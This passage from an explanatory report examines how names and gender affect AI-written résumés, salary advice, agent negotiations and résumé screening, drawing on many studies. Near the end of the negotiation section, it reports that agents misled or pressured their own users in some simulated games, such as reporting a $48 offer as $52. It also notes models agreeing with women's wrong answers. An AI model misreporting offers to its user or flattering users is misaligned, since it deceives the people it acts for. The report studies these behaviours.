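Finally, they trained a simple classifier to guess from word frequencies whether the model had seen a man's or a woman's name, and another to guess whether the name was German or Turkish. They tested the classifiers on profiles not in the training data, using 30 random splits. The table gives the accuracy and the AUC, which for gender is the chance that the classifier gives a random man's résumé a higher "male" score than a random woman's. Random guessing would score 0.5 on both.

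| Model | Gender, accuracy | Gender, AUC | Ethnicity, accuracy | Ethnicity, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.825 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.499 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.521 | 0.540 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.636 | 0.683 | 0.500 | 0.499 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.670 | 0.754 | 0.500 | 0.503 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.687 | 0.686 | 0.566 | 0.579 |

*The Qwen figures are for the sampling setting that its developers recommend.*

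The classifier could tell men's résumés from women's in most cases, mainly because of the word *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral term for a specialist. It predicted that the applicant was a woman in all 30 runs for GPT-4o-mini, Gemini and Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o-mini's résumés for men more often used *Fachmann* or *Fachfrau*, which the researchers had merged into one neutral form, and Gemini's used *Profi* (a pro). Qwen3-8B's résumés for men more often mentioned sport and called the applicant *ergebnisorientiert* (results-oriented).

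The last of these fits a stereotype, but Leininger and colleagues found little else that did. They counted words associated with assertiveness and ambition, and words associated with warmth and cooperation, and found no consistent difference between men's and women's résumés across the models. The résumés were also about the same length.

Much of the gender signal may come from grammar. A word ending in *-mann* is an awkward fit for a woman, so a model describing one may use *Fachkraft*, the usual inclusive alternative. The researchers' software merged *Fachmann* with *Fachfrau* but left *Fachkraft* as a separate word. Merging all three would probably have hidden much of the signal, because the classifier used only about five words for GPT-4o-mini and seven for Gemini. The researchers didn't try this, and an employer would have to know in advance which words to merge.

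The word does Daniela no obvious harm if her name at the top of the page already suggests that she is a woman. It matters if the employer hides names, or if her agent writes the résumé with her name in view and deletes the name before sending it. Even then, a recruiter who reads *Fachkraft* in one résumé is unlikely to conclude that the applicant is a woman, but a screening program trained on thousands of résumés might infer this.

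Turkish names had almost no detectable effect on the text. For GPT-4o-mini, the ethnicity classifier most often selected the word *Muttersprache* (mother tongue), which appeared mostly in phrases such as "Turkish (mother tongue)", but its weight was close to zero. The profiles were the same for everybody, so the model made up any extra mentions of a mother tongue under Turkish names. A false claim like this could embarrass an applicant at the interview, although it was too rare to help the classifier.

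So these models seldom invented languages or community activities, which make ethnicity easy to guess when a user's own material includes them. However, the models in this experiment were small or cheap, and they wrote everything from a questionnaire. Many people instead write a draft and have a model edit it, which could weaken or strengthen the effect.

### Prices, reference letters and fairy tales

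Well before agents could send messages, researchers began to test whether names affect a model's answers. *What's in a Name?* (Haim, Salinas and Nyarko, 2024) used 42 prompts to ask GPT-4 for a number concerning a named person, such as how much to offer for that person's bicycle, what starting salary to offer a job candidate or how likely a chess player was to win. The study ran each prompt 100 times with each of 40 names, which gave 168,000 answers. Names associated with white men generally got the most favourable numbers and names associated with Black women the least favourable. Other models, including GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM-2, gave similar results.

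In the buying and hiring prompts, the name belonged to the person on the other side of the deal. An agent with the same bias could therefore offer a seller called DaShawn Washington less for his bicycle than it would offer a seller with a typically white name. He would lose money because of an agent he never chose to use.

Haim and colleagues also varied how much information they gave GPT-4. For a car, one prompt gave no details, another gave the make, model and year, and a third added an estimated market value. Descriptions had inconsistent effects and sometimes widened the gaps between names, but a number, such as the market value, removed the gaps in most scenarios. GPT-4 seems to have relied less on the name when it had a relevant number, as an employer does when a letter is informative.

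They also describe an experiment much closer to drafting, in which Wan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Alpaca, an early open model, write reference letters from biographical details. Wan's team found substantial gender differences in the letters' vocabulary and style. Leininger and colleagues' word counts showed no such broad difference in German résumés, possibly because they used newer models or because a reference letter has more room for praise than a résumé.

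OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, also from 2024, summarises a study of how a user's own name affects ordinary conversations. The study covered 66 tasks in nine domains, six language models, two genders and four racial or ethnic groups, and found subtle but systematic differences between groups. The company notes that the study was mainly in English and used common US names, and that names may not be the only source of information a chatbot has about its user.

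OpenAI has since turned part of this work into a routine test, which it ran on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in 2026. The user opens with a greeting that includes a name, such as Ashley or Brian, and then makes a request, such as "Write a fairytale." GPT-4o compares the answers for male and female names and rates how far they differ in harmful stereotypes. The test has more than 600 prompts, which OpenAI chose because GPT-4o-mini often gave biased answers to them. The company estimates these prompts are about ten times harder than everyday use, so it divides the result by ten before publishing each model's score.

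A good score on this test is fairly weak evidence of how a model handles job applications or salary requests. The rater looks for harmful stereotypes, and a polite letter with a salary request $5,000 lower contains none. The published score compares only male and female names, so it doesn't measure racial differences. A new model could also score well because the prompts target the weaknesses of an older one.

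Some recent tests have found little or no effect of names. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave 17 models the same medical cases with the patient's race and sex changed, either stated outright or suggested only by a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons in their larger study remained significant after correction for multiple testing. When they corrected within each model separately, the few differences that remained favoured Black patients. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. The same white male patient got the higher opioid dose in 6 to 93 percent of responses, depending on the model.

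These results may differ from those on prices because the tasks differ. The researchers' own cases gave the patient's history, behaviour and vital signs, and the model had to answer in a fixed format. A model asked to name a salary from a job title has much less information. The researchers' results on opioids are less certain than those on pain ratings, because the smaller study couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

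### Salary advice by gender and origin

Two recent studies of salary negotiation found clear differences. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025) asked four models what opening salary a user should request for a job in Denver. The user was a junior or senior specialist in one of five fields and stated one fact about themselves: their sex, their ethnicity, or that they were an expatriate, a migrant or a refugee. Each model answered every version 30 times.

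The researchers compared the answers within each category, for example Black with white users, and found a significant difference in 111 of 400 comparisons, or 27.8 percent. At the usual threshold, chance alone would produce about 20 significant differences. Women often got substantially lower figures than men, and figures were also lower for people of colour and Hispanic users. Expatriates tended to get higher figures and refugees mostly lower ones. When the researchers combined the traits with the highest averages into one persona and those with the lowest into another, the "male Asian expatriate" got significantly higher figures than the "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 tests.

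Few people introduce themselves this way to an assistant, but Sorokovikova and colleagues point out that an assistant with a memory may already have these details from earlier conversations. An agent that has helped someone with a visa application could still have a record of their refugee status when it suggests a salary months later.

The same study found almost no effect on a test of knowledge. When the researchers told four models to answer exam questions as a woman, a refugee or another kind of person, only 5 of 720 comparisons were significant, fewer than chance would normally produce. When the user supplied an answer and asked if it was right, some models agreed with women more often than with men, even when the answer was wrong. An agent that does this might leave more errors uncorrected in a woman's draft, though the study didn't test that.

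*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) reports a much larger study of newer models. In the main experiment, four models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash) answered 80,000 requests for advice on job negotiations. The candidates had the same qualifications, and only first names and pronouns indicated their gender. All four models recommended higher salaries for men. The gap averaged $5,820 but ranged from $1,594 with Llama to $15,915 with Claude. The average depends on how the models are weighted, so the paper puts more emphasis on the results for each model. An earlier experiment with 6,000 open-ended requests, in which users stated their gender, found a gap of $2,408.

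The models also gave men a wider negotiating range. The gap between Claude's lowest and highest salaries was $60,596 for men and $53,704 for women.

Each model then ranked 25 things that a candidate could negotiate, from most to least important. Born and colleagues report the differences as odds ratios, where a figure above 1 means that a term tended to rank higher for women and a figure below 1 that it tended to rank higher for men:

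| Term | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 |
| Parental leave | 2.26 |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 |
| Reduced hours or part-time work | 1.48 |
| Salary increases | 0.75 |
| Severance package | 0.73 |
| Relocation assistance | 0.63 |
| Stock options or equity | 0.61 |

Only wellness programmes showed no significant difference. Born and colleagues also asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each term with a traditional breadwinner or a traditional caregiver. The more strongly people linked a term to caregiving, the higher the models tended to rank it for women relative to men (a correlation of 0.71).

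The researchers used only names that suggest a white candidate, so they can't say whether race changes the pattern. They also compared women only with men, not with candidates of unstated gender, so we can't tell whether the models lowered their figures for women or raised them for men.

Nor did they measure what people do with the advice. A woman who reads a low figure on her screen might ignore it, look up salaries elsewhere or ask for more. If an agent negotiates for her, it can send its own figure to the employer, and she may never learn that a man would have asked for more. Suppose that half of the average $5,820 gap ends up in her starting salary and that she then gets a 3 percent rise every year. Over ten years, she would earn about $33,000 less. (The half and the 3 percent are invented.)

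### When parental leave belongs on the list

Some differences between drafts are appropriate. A consultant named Daniela may well want her German résumé to use the feminine job title, *Beraterin*. A harder case is a 35-year-old woman who asks her agent to prepare for a negotiation over a marketing manager's job and doesn't mention her family. The agent puts parental leave and flexible hours near the top of her list of things to ask for, where it would have put stock options for a man who made the same request.

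One can defend the agent. Born and colleagues accept that women may, on average, value flexible work more than men do. If so, the agent is making a reasonable guess about what a female user wants. She might also be glad that it raised parental leave, which some people hesitate to bring up. The agent has to put the list in some order, and it would be less helpful if it ignored everything it knows about her.

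Born and colleagues reply that applying a group average to someone who has said nothing about her preferences is statistical discrimination, even if the average is accurate. They add that preferences depend partly on circumstances, citing research that men and women differ less in how much they want family-friendly terms when they can see what those terms cost in long-term pay. An agent that moves flexible hours up a woman's list of priorities without mentioning that cost could steer her towards a choice she wouldn't otherwise make.

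Their argument seems stronger, mainly because the agent can ask her what matters to her. Asking takes a few seconds, while a wrong guess could lose her shares in the company. Candidates can press only a few demands, so moving parental leave up the list pushes something else down. If the agent sends the list to the employer, the employer may also infer that she is planning to have a child, which she never said. The agent's guess from her first name would then give the employer a new reason to discriminate against her.

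The guess can hurt men too. In the open-ended experiment, only 31 percent of the mentions of parental leave were in advice to men, so a father who would have liked several months at home might not think to ask for them.

A workable rule is that the agent may respond to anything the user has told it, provided it would respond the same way to someone with a different name. If a woman says that she has a two-year-old and needs to leave by five, the agent should put flexible hours at the top of her list, and it should do the same for a father who says this. If neither has mentioned it, both should get the same list or the same question.

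The lower salary figure is harder to defend as personalisation. Someone might accept less pay in return for flexible hours, but the models recommended less without suggesting such a trade. A better defence is that a lower request might get a better result if employers react badly to women who ask for a lot. But then the agent should explain the risk and let the user choose the figure, since she may prefer to ask for more.

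### Keeping the name out of the draft

The simplest remedy is to hide the name from the model. An ordinary program can replace the name with a neutral marker, pass the notes to the model and put the name back in the finished message. Leininger and colleagues recommend leaving names out of prompts but did not test this. Removing the name hardly needs testing, because a model can't react to a name it never receives, but researchers still need to test how much the model infers from pronouns, stored memories and other cues in the user's material.

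In German, a model that isn't given the user's gender has to write either the masculine *Berater* or a neutral term, and Daniela may want neither. A separate program could correct the gendered endings afterwards, as long as it can't change anything else.

Keeping the name out also doesn't guarantee good advice. Daniel and Daniela would get the same salary figure, but it might be the lower one, which would lose Daniel money without helping Daniela. Before relying on nameless drafts, a developer should compare them with drafts for both men and women.

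To find out whether an agent's drafts depend on names, a developer can swap the names, as in a correspondence experiment, and look for differences in the wording, the claims and the numbers. Young and Matthews's advice for audits of medical AI applies here as well:

- Use several names per group, because a single name may have associations of its own. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), which tests how names affect résumé screening by language models, draws on 40 first names for each of eight combinations of race and gender.
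- Compare drafts that the model generated with the same random seed, so that less of the difference comes from chance.
- Run the same name twice to see how much drafts vary anyway. In one study that they cite, a medical agent gave a different answer in 8.7 percent of repeated pairs with nothing changed.
- Test the exact version and settings that people will use, since results can change with either.

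One swap tells a user very little. Born and colleagues report standardised gaps in salary advice (the gap divided by the spread of the answers) of between 0.14 and 0.56, depending on the model. If the figures follow a bell curve, a man's draft would ask for more than a woman's in about 54 percent of random pairs at the low end and 65 percent at the high end, where 50 percent would mean no difference. A standard rule of thumb for the number of drafts needed per group is

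n ≈ 16 / d²

where d is the standardised gap. This gives a test an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap. At 0.56, it takes about 50 drafts for men and 50 for women, and at 0.14 about 800 for each. A company can do this in an afternoon, but few jobseekers would.

The comparison also needs a suitable measure. Someone reading two German résumés side by side would probably see nothing wrong with *Fachkraft*, which became noticeable only when a classifier went through hundreds of résumés. For salaries, comparing the averages is enough. For lists of demands, Born and colleagues' ranking task would work, since each item can look sensible by itself.

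Swapping names only detects a problem. To close the gap, an agent could generate a figure under many different names and use the average for everyone, but this would take more computing time. Born and colleagues suggest that developers could also design systems to counteract stereotyped priorities, for instance by making sure that women hear about stock options. They did not test such a system, and one that pushes every woman towards stock options would still be guessing from her name.

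Giving the model a relevant number is the remedy with the best direct evidence. In Haim and colleagues' experiments, providing a market value or a previous salary removed most of the differences between names. For pay, a published salary range for the job would be better than the user's previous salary, which may already reflect discrimination. An agent with web access can look up a range before drafting. But this remedy still needs testing on the models that now write people's salary requests, because Haim and colleagues tested GPT-4 and other models of its time, and Sorokovikova and colleagues' prompts included no such figure.

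## Agents that negotiate: the effect of who instructs them and which model they run on

A car dealer who haggles has a chance to treat the buyer worse with every offer, while someone who ignores an inquiry has only one. AI agents can now do the haggling for the buyer. The American company CarEdge launched such an agent in July 2025, and its chief executive told Fortune that it had more than 2,000 paying customers within two months.

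Whether a negotiating agent narrows a price gap between buyers depends on the cause of the gap. A dealer may ask some buyers for more because of their race or gender, or some buyers may bargain less well than others.

### Identical bargaining at 153 car dealerships

Ayres and Siegelman (1995), in *Race and Gender Discrimination in Bargaining for a New Car*, sent 38 testers to 153 dealerships in the Chicago area to isolate the dealer's part. Each pair of testers consisted of a white man and either a white woman, a Black woman or a Black man. Both bargained for the same model at the same dealership, usually within a few days of each other. All the testers were 28 to 32 years old, with similar education, clothes and rented cars. None of them knew that the study was about discrimination or that a second tester would visit.

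The testers memorised a script:

1. Choose a car, mention that you can arrange your own financing, and wait for the dealer to name a price. Ask for one after five minutes.
2. Wait another five minutes, then offer what the car cost the dealer, according to the researchers' estimate.
3. If the dealer lowers the price, raise your offer by a fixed rule. At some dealerships, the new offer was halfway between the dealer's price and the tester's last offer. At others, testers closed 20 percent of the distance between their last offer and the sticker price, whatever the dealer did.
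4. Stop when the dealer tries to accept an offer or refuses to continue.

The table shows how much profit the dealers' offers would have earned them.

| Tester | Profit in first offer | Profit in final offer | Final gap to white men | Share of first profit conceded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | $1,019 | $564 | – | 45% |
| White women | $1,127 | $657 | $90 | 42% |
| Black women | $1,337 | $975 | $410 | 27% |
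| Black men | $1,954 | $1,665 | $1,100 | 15% |

The gap for white women is too small to distinguish from zero. Bargaining widened the gap for Black testers because dealers conceded least to the people they had quoted the highest prices, although the differences in concessions aren't statistically significant by themselves. Only five of the testers were Black men, so one man's manner could have affected their average. The order of the groups was also different in an earlier Chicago test, though white men got the best price in both. *Further Evidence of Discrimination* (Ayres 1995) reports that dealers in the earlier test asked Black women for more than three times the markup they asked of white men, and Black men for more than twice.

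These offers went to people who never bought a car. Real buyers can try another dealer, which may be one reason the sales records in the study of internet car buying show a premium of only about 2 percent for Black and Hispanic customers.

Ayres and Siegelman found some support for two explanations, dislike and guesses about what a buyer would pay, but their data don't clearly favour either. A dealer could profit from such guesses even if Black buyers were no richer and most would pay less than a typical white buyer. Some dealerships may earn up to half their profit from a tenth of their sales, so if slightly more Black than white buyers would accept a very high markup, a dealer could increase its profit by quoting all Black buyers a high price.

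The testers all bargained in the same way, much like software agents running the same program, and the gap remained because the dealer could see them. An AI agent that gives every user an excellent strategy but also gives the dealer their names could therefore leave much of this gap in place.

### Bargaining without seeing the other person

Greenberg and Petrie (2025), in *Communication architecture affects gender differences in negotiation*, tested what happens when negotiators can't tell each other's gender. They paired strangers as buyer and seller of a fictitious good. The buyer privately valued it at 45 to 55 units and it cost the seller 10 to 20, so each pair had about 35 units to divide. Pairs had five minutes to negotiate, and after the third minute the amount to divide shrank by 2 units every 20 seconds. Some pairs communicated by video, by voice or by chat with a photo. Others used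 anonymous chat or spoke through software that disguised their voices.

Women earned 6.2 percent less than men when the channel revealed gender and the same as men when it hid gender. Hiding gender lowered men's earnings to the women's level without raising women's earnings. The money the men lost must therefore have disappeared from the bargain, and delay is a likely cause, because pairs who couldn't talk normally took longer to agree. Half of 35 units is about 17, so the men's lead was only about one unit, which is also roughly what each side loses from 20 seconds of late bargaining if they share the loss. Agents that settle in seconds might avoid this loss.

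When gender was visible, men were also more likely than women to lie about what the good was worth to them, and they told bigger lies. If men and women use the same agent with the same instructions, this difference should disappear.

Dolan (2026), in *People prefer negotiating with women over men, study suggests*, reports on research in which women negotiated financial results equal to men's and left the people they bargained with more satisfied.

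### Nearly six hundred sets of instructions for one car

Hiding who the user is doesn't remove the second possible source of a gap, differences in how people bargain. When an agent negotiates for them, those differences would come from how they instruct it. Imas, Lee and Misra (2026), in *Agentic Interactions*, built a market to measure this. Their agents had no access to anyone's gender, age or other characteristics.

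Each participant wrote instructions for two agents, one that would buy a used car and one that would sell it. The car was a 2020 Toyota Camry with 45,000 miles and no accidents. A seller who reached no agreement would trade it in for $18,000, and a buyer who reached none would pay a dealer $22,000, so each pair of agents had $4,000 to divide. Participants saw examples of good and bad instructions and could run as many practice negotiations as they liked. Their bonus was the average amount their buyer and seller agents won, divided by 1,000. Someone whose agents always won the full $4,000 would have earned only $4, so participants had little financial incentive to spend long on their instructions.

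Everyone had the same car, information and goal, so two buyer agents differed only in their users' instructions. Each agent then negotiated with many counterparts. If one seller agent gets about $21,000 from nearly every buyer and another gets about $19,500, the difference can't be due to which buyers they happened to face. For comparison, other people bargained over the same car themselves, in real time.

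Even when the agents ran on the same model, their deals varied slightly more than those of the human pairs. *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary by eLLMo, which sells simulated customers and uses the study to promote them, reports 16.5 percent higher variance with agents. That makes the typical distance from the average only about 8 percent larger. The deals differed more in how often they were equal. About 35 percent of human deals split the $4,000 equally, compared with about 14 percent of agents' deals, and some agents left the seller with almost nothing. People seem to treat an equal split as a fair place to stop, while an agent may not do so unless its user mentions it.

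Bronevetsky (2026), who hosted a talk by Imas, recorded that 73 percent of the variation in the agents' results was associated with who had written their instructions. The rest would include the model's randomness and how particular pairs of agents interacted. Measured traits, such as demographics, personality and negotiating experience, explained about 16.9 percent. The text of the instructions explained 63 percent, after the researchers had converted it into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content and style. These shares overlap because people's traits, such as caution, affect the instructions they write. Agents with similar instructions tended to get similar results, but the 63 percent figure can't be used to tell which instructions work.

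Imas and colleagues use the term machine fluency for the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues what its user wants. Someone can know what she wants and still lack this skill. For instance, a selling agent told to get the best deal possible might take this as a reason to close quickly. According to Bronevetsky, the bad instructions shown to participants as examples set only strict limits, such as a minimum price, while the good ones explained the goal and a strategy for reaching it. Participants were better at instructing buying agents than selling agents, so a person may be fluent in one task and not in another.

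### How gender can predict a price that no agent connects with it

Gender was among the traits that helped predict how well an agent did, and *Agentic Interactions* reports that some of these effects were the reverse of those in human bargaining. According to eLLMo, women sellers did worse than men when they bargained for themselves, but their agents did better than men's agents. The company gives no figure for either gap, and both could be small, since gender is only one of many traits that together explained 16.9 percent of the variation.

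A little notation makes it easier to see how this can happen. Let P(n, s) be the price that a seller asks of a buyer known to be n who bargains by strategy s. Ayres and Siegelman kept s the same and measured

P(Black man, s) − P(white man, s)

In the agent market the seller never learns n, so the price depends only on the strategy. If s_F and s_M are the strategies that women and men typically write, the gender gap is

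P(s_F) − P(s_M)

The first is a name effect and the second a text effect, as with job applications and rental inquiries. Gender can affect what people have learned about haggling, how much they expect to get and how firmly they phrase it. These differences show up in the instructions, and the agent acts on them with no information about their source.

The counterpart would have given the same price to a man who had written the woman's instructions, so the price difference isn't discrimination on its part. A user who gets a bad price would have to look for the cause in her instructions or her own agent.

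That conclusion assumes that the instructions affect the price only through the strategy. But a woman's agent might pick up some of her writing style, which might lead the other agent to treat her worse. Her own agent could also infer her gender from her instructions and aim for less money, as models did when a woman's name appeared in a request for salary advice. Researchers could check for both by rewriting all the instructions in one neutral style, keeping the strategies the same, and running the market again. If gender still predicted the price, the strategies would be the likely cause.

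One possible reason women's seller agents did better is that someone who writes a plan in private doesn't have to press another person for money, which may be where women lost out in human bargaining. Another is that women may have written warmer instructions. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) analysed more than 180,000 negotiations between agents whose instructions came from entrants in an international competition. The agents bargained over a chair, a rental contract and the terms of a job, according to MIT Sloan. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming value for themselves. These results don't show whether women's instructions in the car market were warmer than men's.

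### A market with stronger and weaker agents

In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested what happens when some people have a better agent than others. In December 2025, 69 employees at its San Francisco office let Claude agents trade their belongings, which included a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers shaped the agent's instructions. Each agent had $100 to spend and could not consult its user once trading began.

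Four separate markets ran at once, with the same people and goods in each. In two, everyone's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real, and its 186 deals were worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants didn't know which market was real until they had filled in a survey.

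Anthropic assigned the models at random, so the differences in results are good evidence that a weaker model costs its user money. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, which are 13 and 12 percent of the average price of $20.05. In one case, a seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The average price differences may be slightly too high, since only completed deals have prices and Opus agents may have been better at finding good opportunities.

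The users hardly noticed the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated the Opus deals 4.05 and the Haiku deals 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked their results from all four markets, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. They could see all the results, which a customer in an ordinary market never can. Ayres and Siegelman made a similar point about car buyers, who have little way of learning what anyone else paid.

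*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), a study of bargaining between shopping agents, also found that stronger agents exploit weaker ones. According to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, buyers with weaker agents paid about 2 percent more in retail negotiations than buyers whose agents were as capable as the seller's. This gap is much smaller than in Project Deal, perhaps because the price of a new phone is better known than that of a broken bike. Individual deals can be much worse than the average. One buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000, and the agent bought it for $900.

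### Why instructions mattered in one market and not the other

Some Anthropic employees wanted their agents to be nice to colleagues, and others told theirs to negotiate hard and start low. The aggressive instructions made no statistically significant difference to whether an item sold or what it sold for, and buyers who gave them didn't pay less. Anthropic acknowledges that this is somewhat in tension with Imas and colleagues' result.

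One reason is that Project Deal had little power to detect such an effect. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated 56 cents more, with a p-value of 0.778, which implies a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly $3 less to $4 more. An aggressive style could therefore have saved buyers as much as a better model did without the experiment detecting it. The effect was easier to detect in the car market because every agent bargained for the same $4,000 against many opponents.

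The two studies also measured instructions differently. Imas and colleagues used everything in the instructions to predict the outcome. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and classify each person as aggressive or not, which ignores whether they explained when to walk away or how to respond to a low offer. The classification also leaves out the price, which is the clearest instruction a seller can give. Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had also asked for about $26 more on average, and the effect was no longer significant once Anthropic adjusted for this. The adjustment is reasonable if their goods were better, but if they asked for more money for similar goods, it removed part of the effect of their instructions.

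How each study collected instructions probably matters most for inequality between users. Participants in the car market had to write a strategy themselves, so their instructions reflected how fluently they wrote. In Project Deal, people only had to answer Claude's questions. An interview may give someone who has never written a prompt nearly as good an agent as an expert gets. Neither experiment tested this directly, but a study could easily do so by having half the participants in the car market answer questions instead of writing a strategy.

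A better model seems to matter more when only one side has it. Imas reported that better models made little difference in the car market, where both sides ran on the same model, so replacing it improved the buyer and the seller together. Better models clearly made a difference in Project Deal, whose mixed markets gave some people a better model than the person they were dealing with. The average price was $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus and $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku.

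### Users who stay involved

*Choose Your Agent* (2026) points out that the car market and the international competition both leave out how much control users keep during a negotiation. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, varied that control in 11,200 simulated negotiations with eight models and seven bargaining games. The agent either received a written description of what its user wanted, or could ask the user questions before and during the bargaining and needed the user's consent to close the deal.

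Agents with an involved user won 13.7 percent more on average. The gain was 7.0 percent when the user took part only in the opening conversation, and there was none when the user always replied with something like "I'll leave it to you". The benefit was 35.8 percent in a simple sale of a single good and 1.4 percent in the sale of a used car, while two games about dividing up several kinds of items showed no significant effect. The model GPT-5.6 Terra simulated the users, and it is probably a better negotiating adviser than many people.

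If real users help as well, an agent will do more for someone who can answer its questions during the day than for someone on a factory shift. But staying involved isn't a complete safeguard. In 14.3 percent of the games, agents misled or wrongly pressured their own users, for example by reporting a $48 offer as $52.

### Trading one price gap for another

Delegating a negotiation to an agent can remove the part of a price gap that comes from the other side knowing who the user is, as long as the agent hides the user's identity until the price is settled. It can also remove gaps that come from differences in how people haggle, if everyone uses an equally good agent with equally good instructions. But delegation creates new gaps when people differ in how well they can instruct an agent, which model they can afford or how much time they have to help the agent.

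The car figures allow a rough comparison of these effects. The markups imply that Ayres and Siegelman's cars cost dealers about $11,000. Suppose that a buyer whose identity is hidden pays what white men paid, about $11,560, if the buyer's agent is as strong as the dealer's, and 2 percent more, or about $230, if it is weaker.

| Buyer | Saved by hiding identity | Lost through a weaker agent | Net result |
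|---|---|---|---|
| Black man | $1,100 | $230 | $870 better |
| Black woman | $410 | $230 | $180 better |
| White woman | $90 | $230 | $140 worse |
| White man | $0 | $230 | $230 worse |

Even with a mediocre agent, the buyers whom dealers treated worst would save money. A weaker agent that lost 12 percent, as buyers did in Project Deal, would cost nearly $1,400 and leave everyone worse off, although the published prices of new cars should limit the loss. The first assumption is also generous. A dealer who can't tell buyers apart might quote everyone a price somewhere between the old ones, so white men would pay more, much as men lost their lead in Greenberg and Petrie's anonymous chats.

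If white buyers mostly had strong agents and Black buyers mostly had weak ones, a racial gap of up to $230 would remain. An audit that used the same agent under different names would find no discrimination, because the dealer would be treating every name alike. Detecting the gap would require comparing the deals that different groups' agents get. A provider could do this by running a stronger model on a sample of its customers' negotiations in a simulated market, as Anthropic did with its parallel runs. It could then tell customers how much the cheaper model costs them.

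The gap in fluency should be easier to close, since a provider can interview users or supply a tested strategy as the default. The gap between models is harder to close while companies charge more for better ones. Having a single model propose terms to both sides might avoid this problem. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) tested a language model's proposals on pairs of people who had already reached their own agreement. Participants with this help were more satisfied with the final terms than those without it, and 93.0 percent of men and 91.8 percent of women accepted the model's proposal. These rates don't show whether the proposals gave men and women equally good terms, and with about 70 people of each gender, the study was too small to rule out a moderate difference in acceptance.

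## When the recipient is also an AI

A recruiter with two hundred applications may never reach the line about an applicant's hobbies, but a screening model processes every line of every application. Chen and Xiao found that models can usually infer an applicant's background from a résumé without a name, so leakage is more likely to matter when a model does the screening.

It is harder to predict how a model will treat applicants once it has inferred their group. It may penalise minority applicants, as many employers do, or favour them, or treat everyone alike. If it favours them, an agent that hides a Black user's name takes away that user's advantage.

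A model also applies one rule to everybody it screens. Human employers vary a lot, so an applicant who meets a prejudiced one can try the next. Someone with a 25 percent chance at each of ten independent employers has a 94 percent chance of at least one callback. If all ten use the same model and it gives the same answer every time, her chance is 25 percent. The answers won't match perfectly, since the jobs differ, but one vendor's mistake can follow an applicant across a whole industry. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers, as Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) recount in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*

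A model is much easier to test for discrimination than an employer. Researchers can give it the same résumé under two names, thousands of times, without the first version influencing its response to the second.

### Whether names change a model's decisions

Earlier audits found bias in both directions, mostly in models that few employers would choose today. Gao and colleagues tested whether the direction depends on the model's age. They ran a correspondence experiment on 14 models released between 2023 and 2026, using 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level US jobs. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of profiles, identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name, and asked for a "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. The table shows the results for six of the models.

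| Model | Released | White minus Black (points) | Male minus female (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35* | −5.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14* | +0.11* |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

*\*Too small to distinguish from zero.*

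GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names by about as much as large US employers do. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names and four showed no clear gap. Most also favoured women. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' training against bias first overshot and then moved towards neutrality. OpenAI's models fit this explanation, but GLM-5.1, the newest model in the study, still favours Black names. The study also includes only one model from 2023, so it can't show that older models in general favoured white applicants.

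A name can affect individual applicants even when the average gap between groups is zero. GPT-5.4-mini gave the two applicants in a pair different answers in 1,775 pairs (7.4 percent), choosing only the white-named applicant in 871 and only the Black-named one in 904. GPT-3.5-turbo, which had a clear racial gap, gave different answers in fewer pairs (5.8 percent). Some of these differences may be random, since models can change their answers even at settings meant to prevent it. An applicant can lose an interview because of her name, or by chance, even if the company's model passes every test for group bias.

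*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found something similar with Indian surnames. Across four models, scores showed no significant association with whether a surname belonged to a disadvantaged caste or tribal group. But one model scored the same weakened résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy, and in other cases the disadvantaged group's name scored higher. The researchers picked out these examples afterwards, so the examples show how much a score can change with the name, but not how often that happens.

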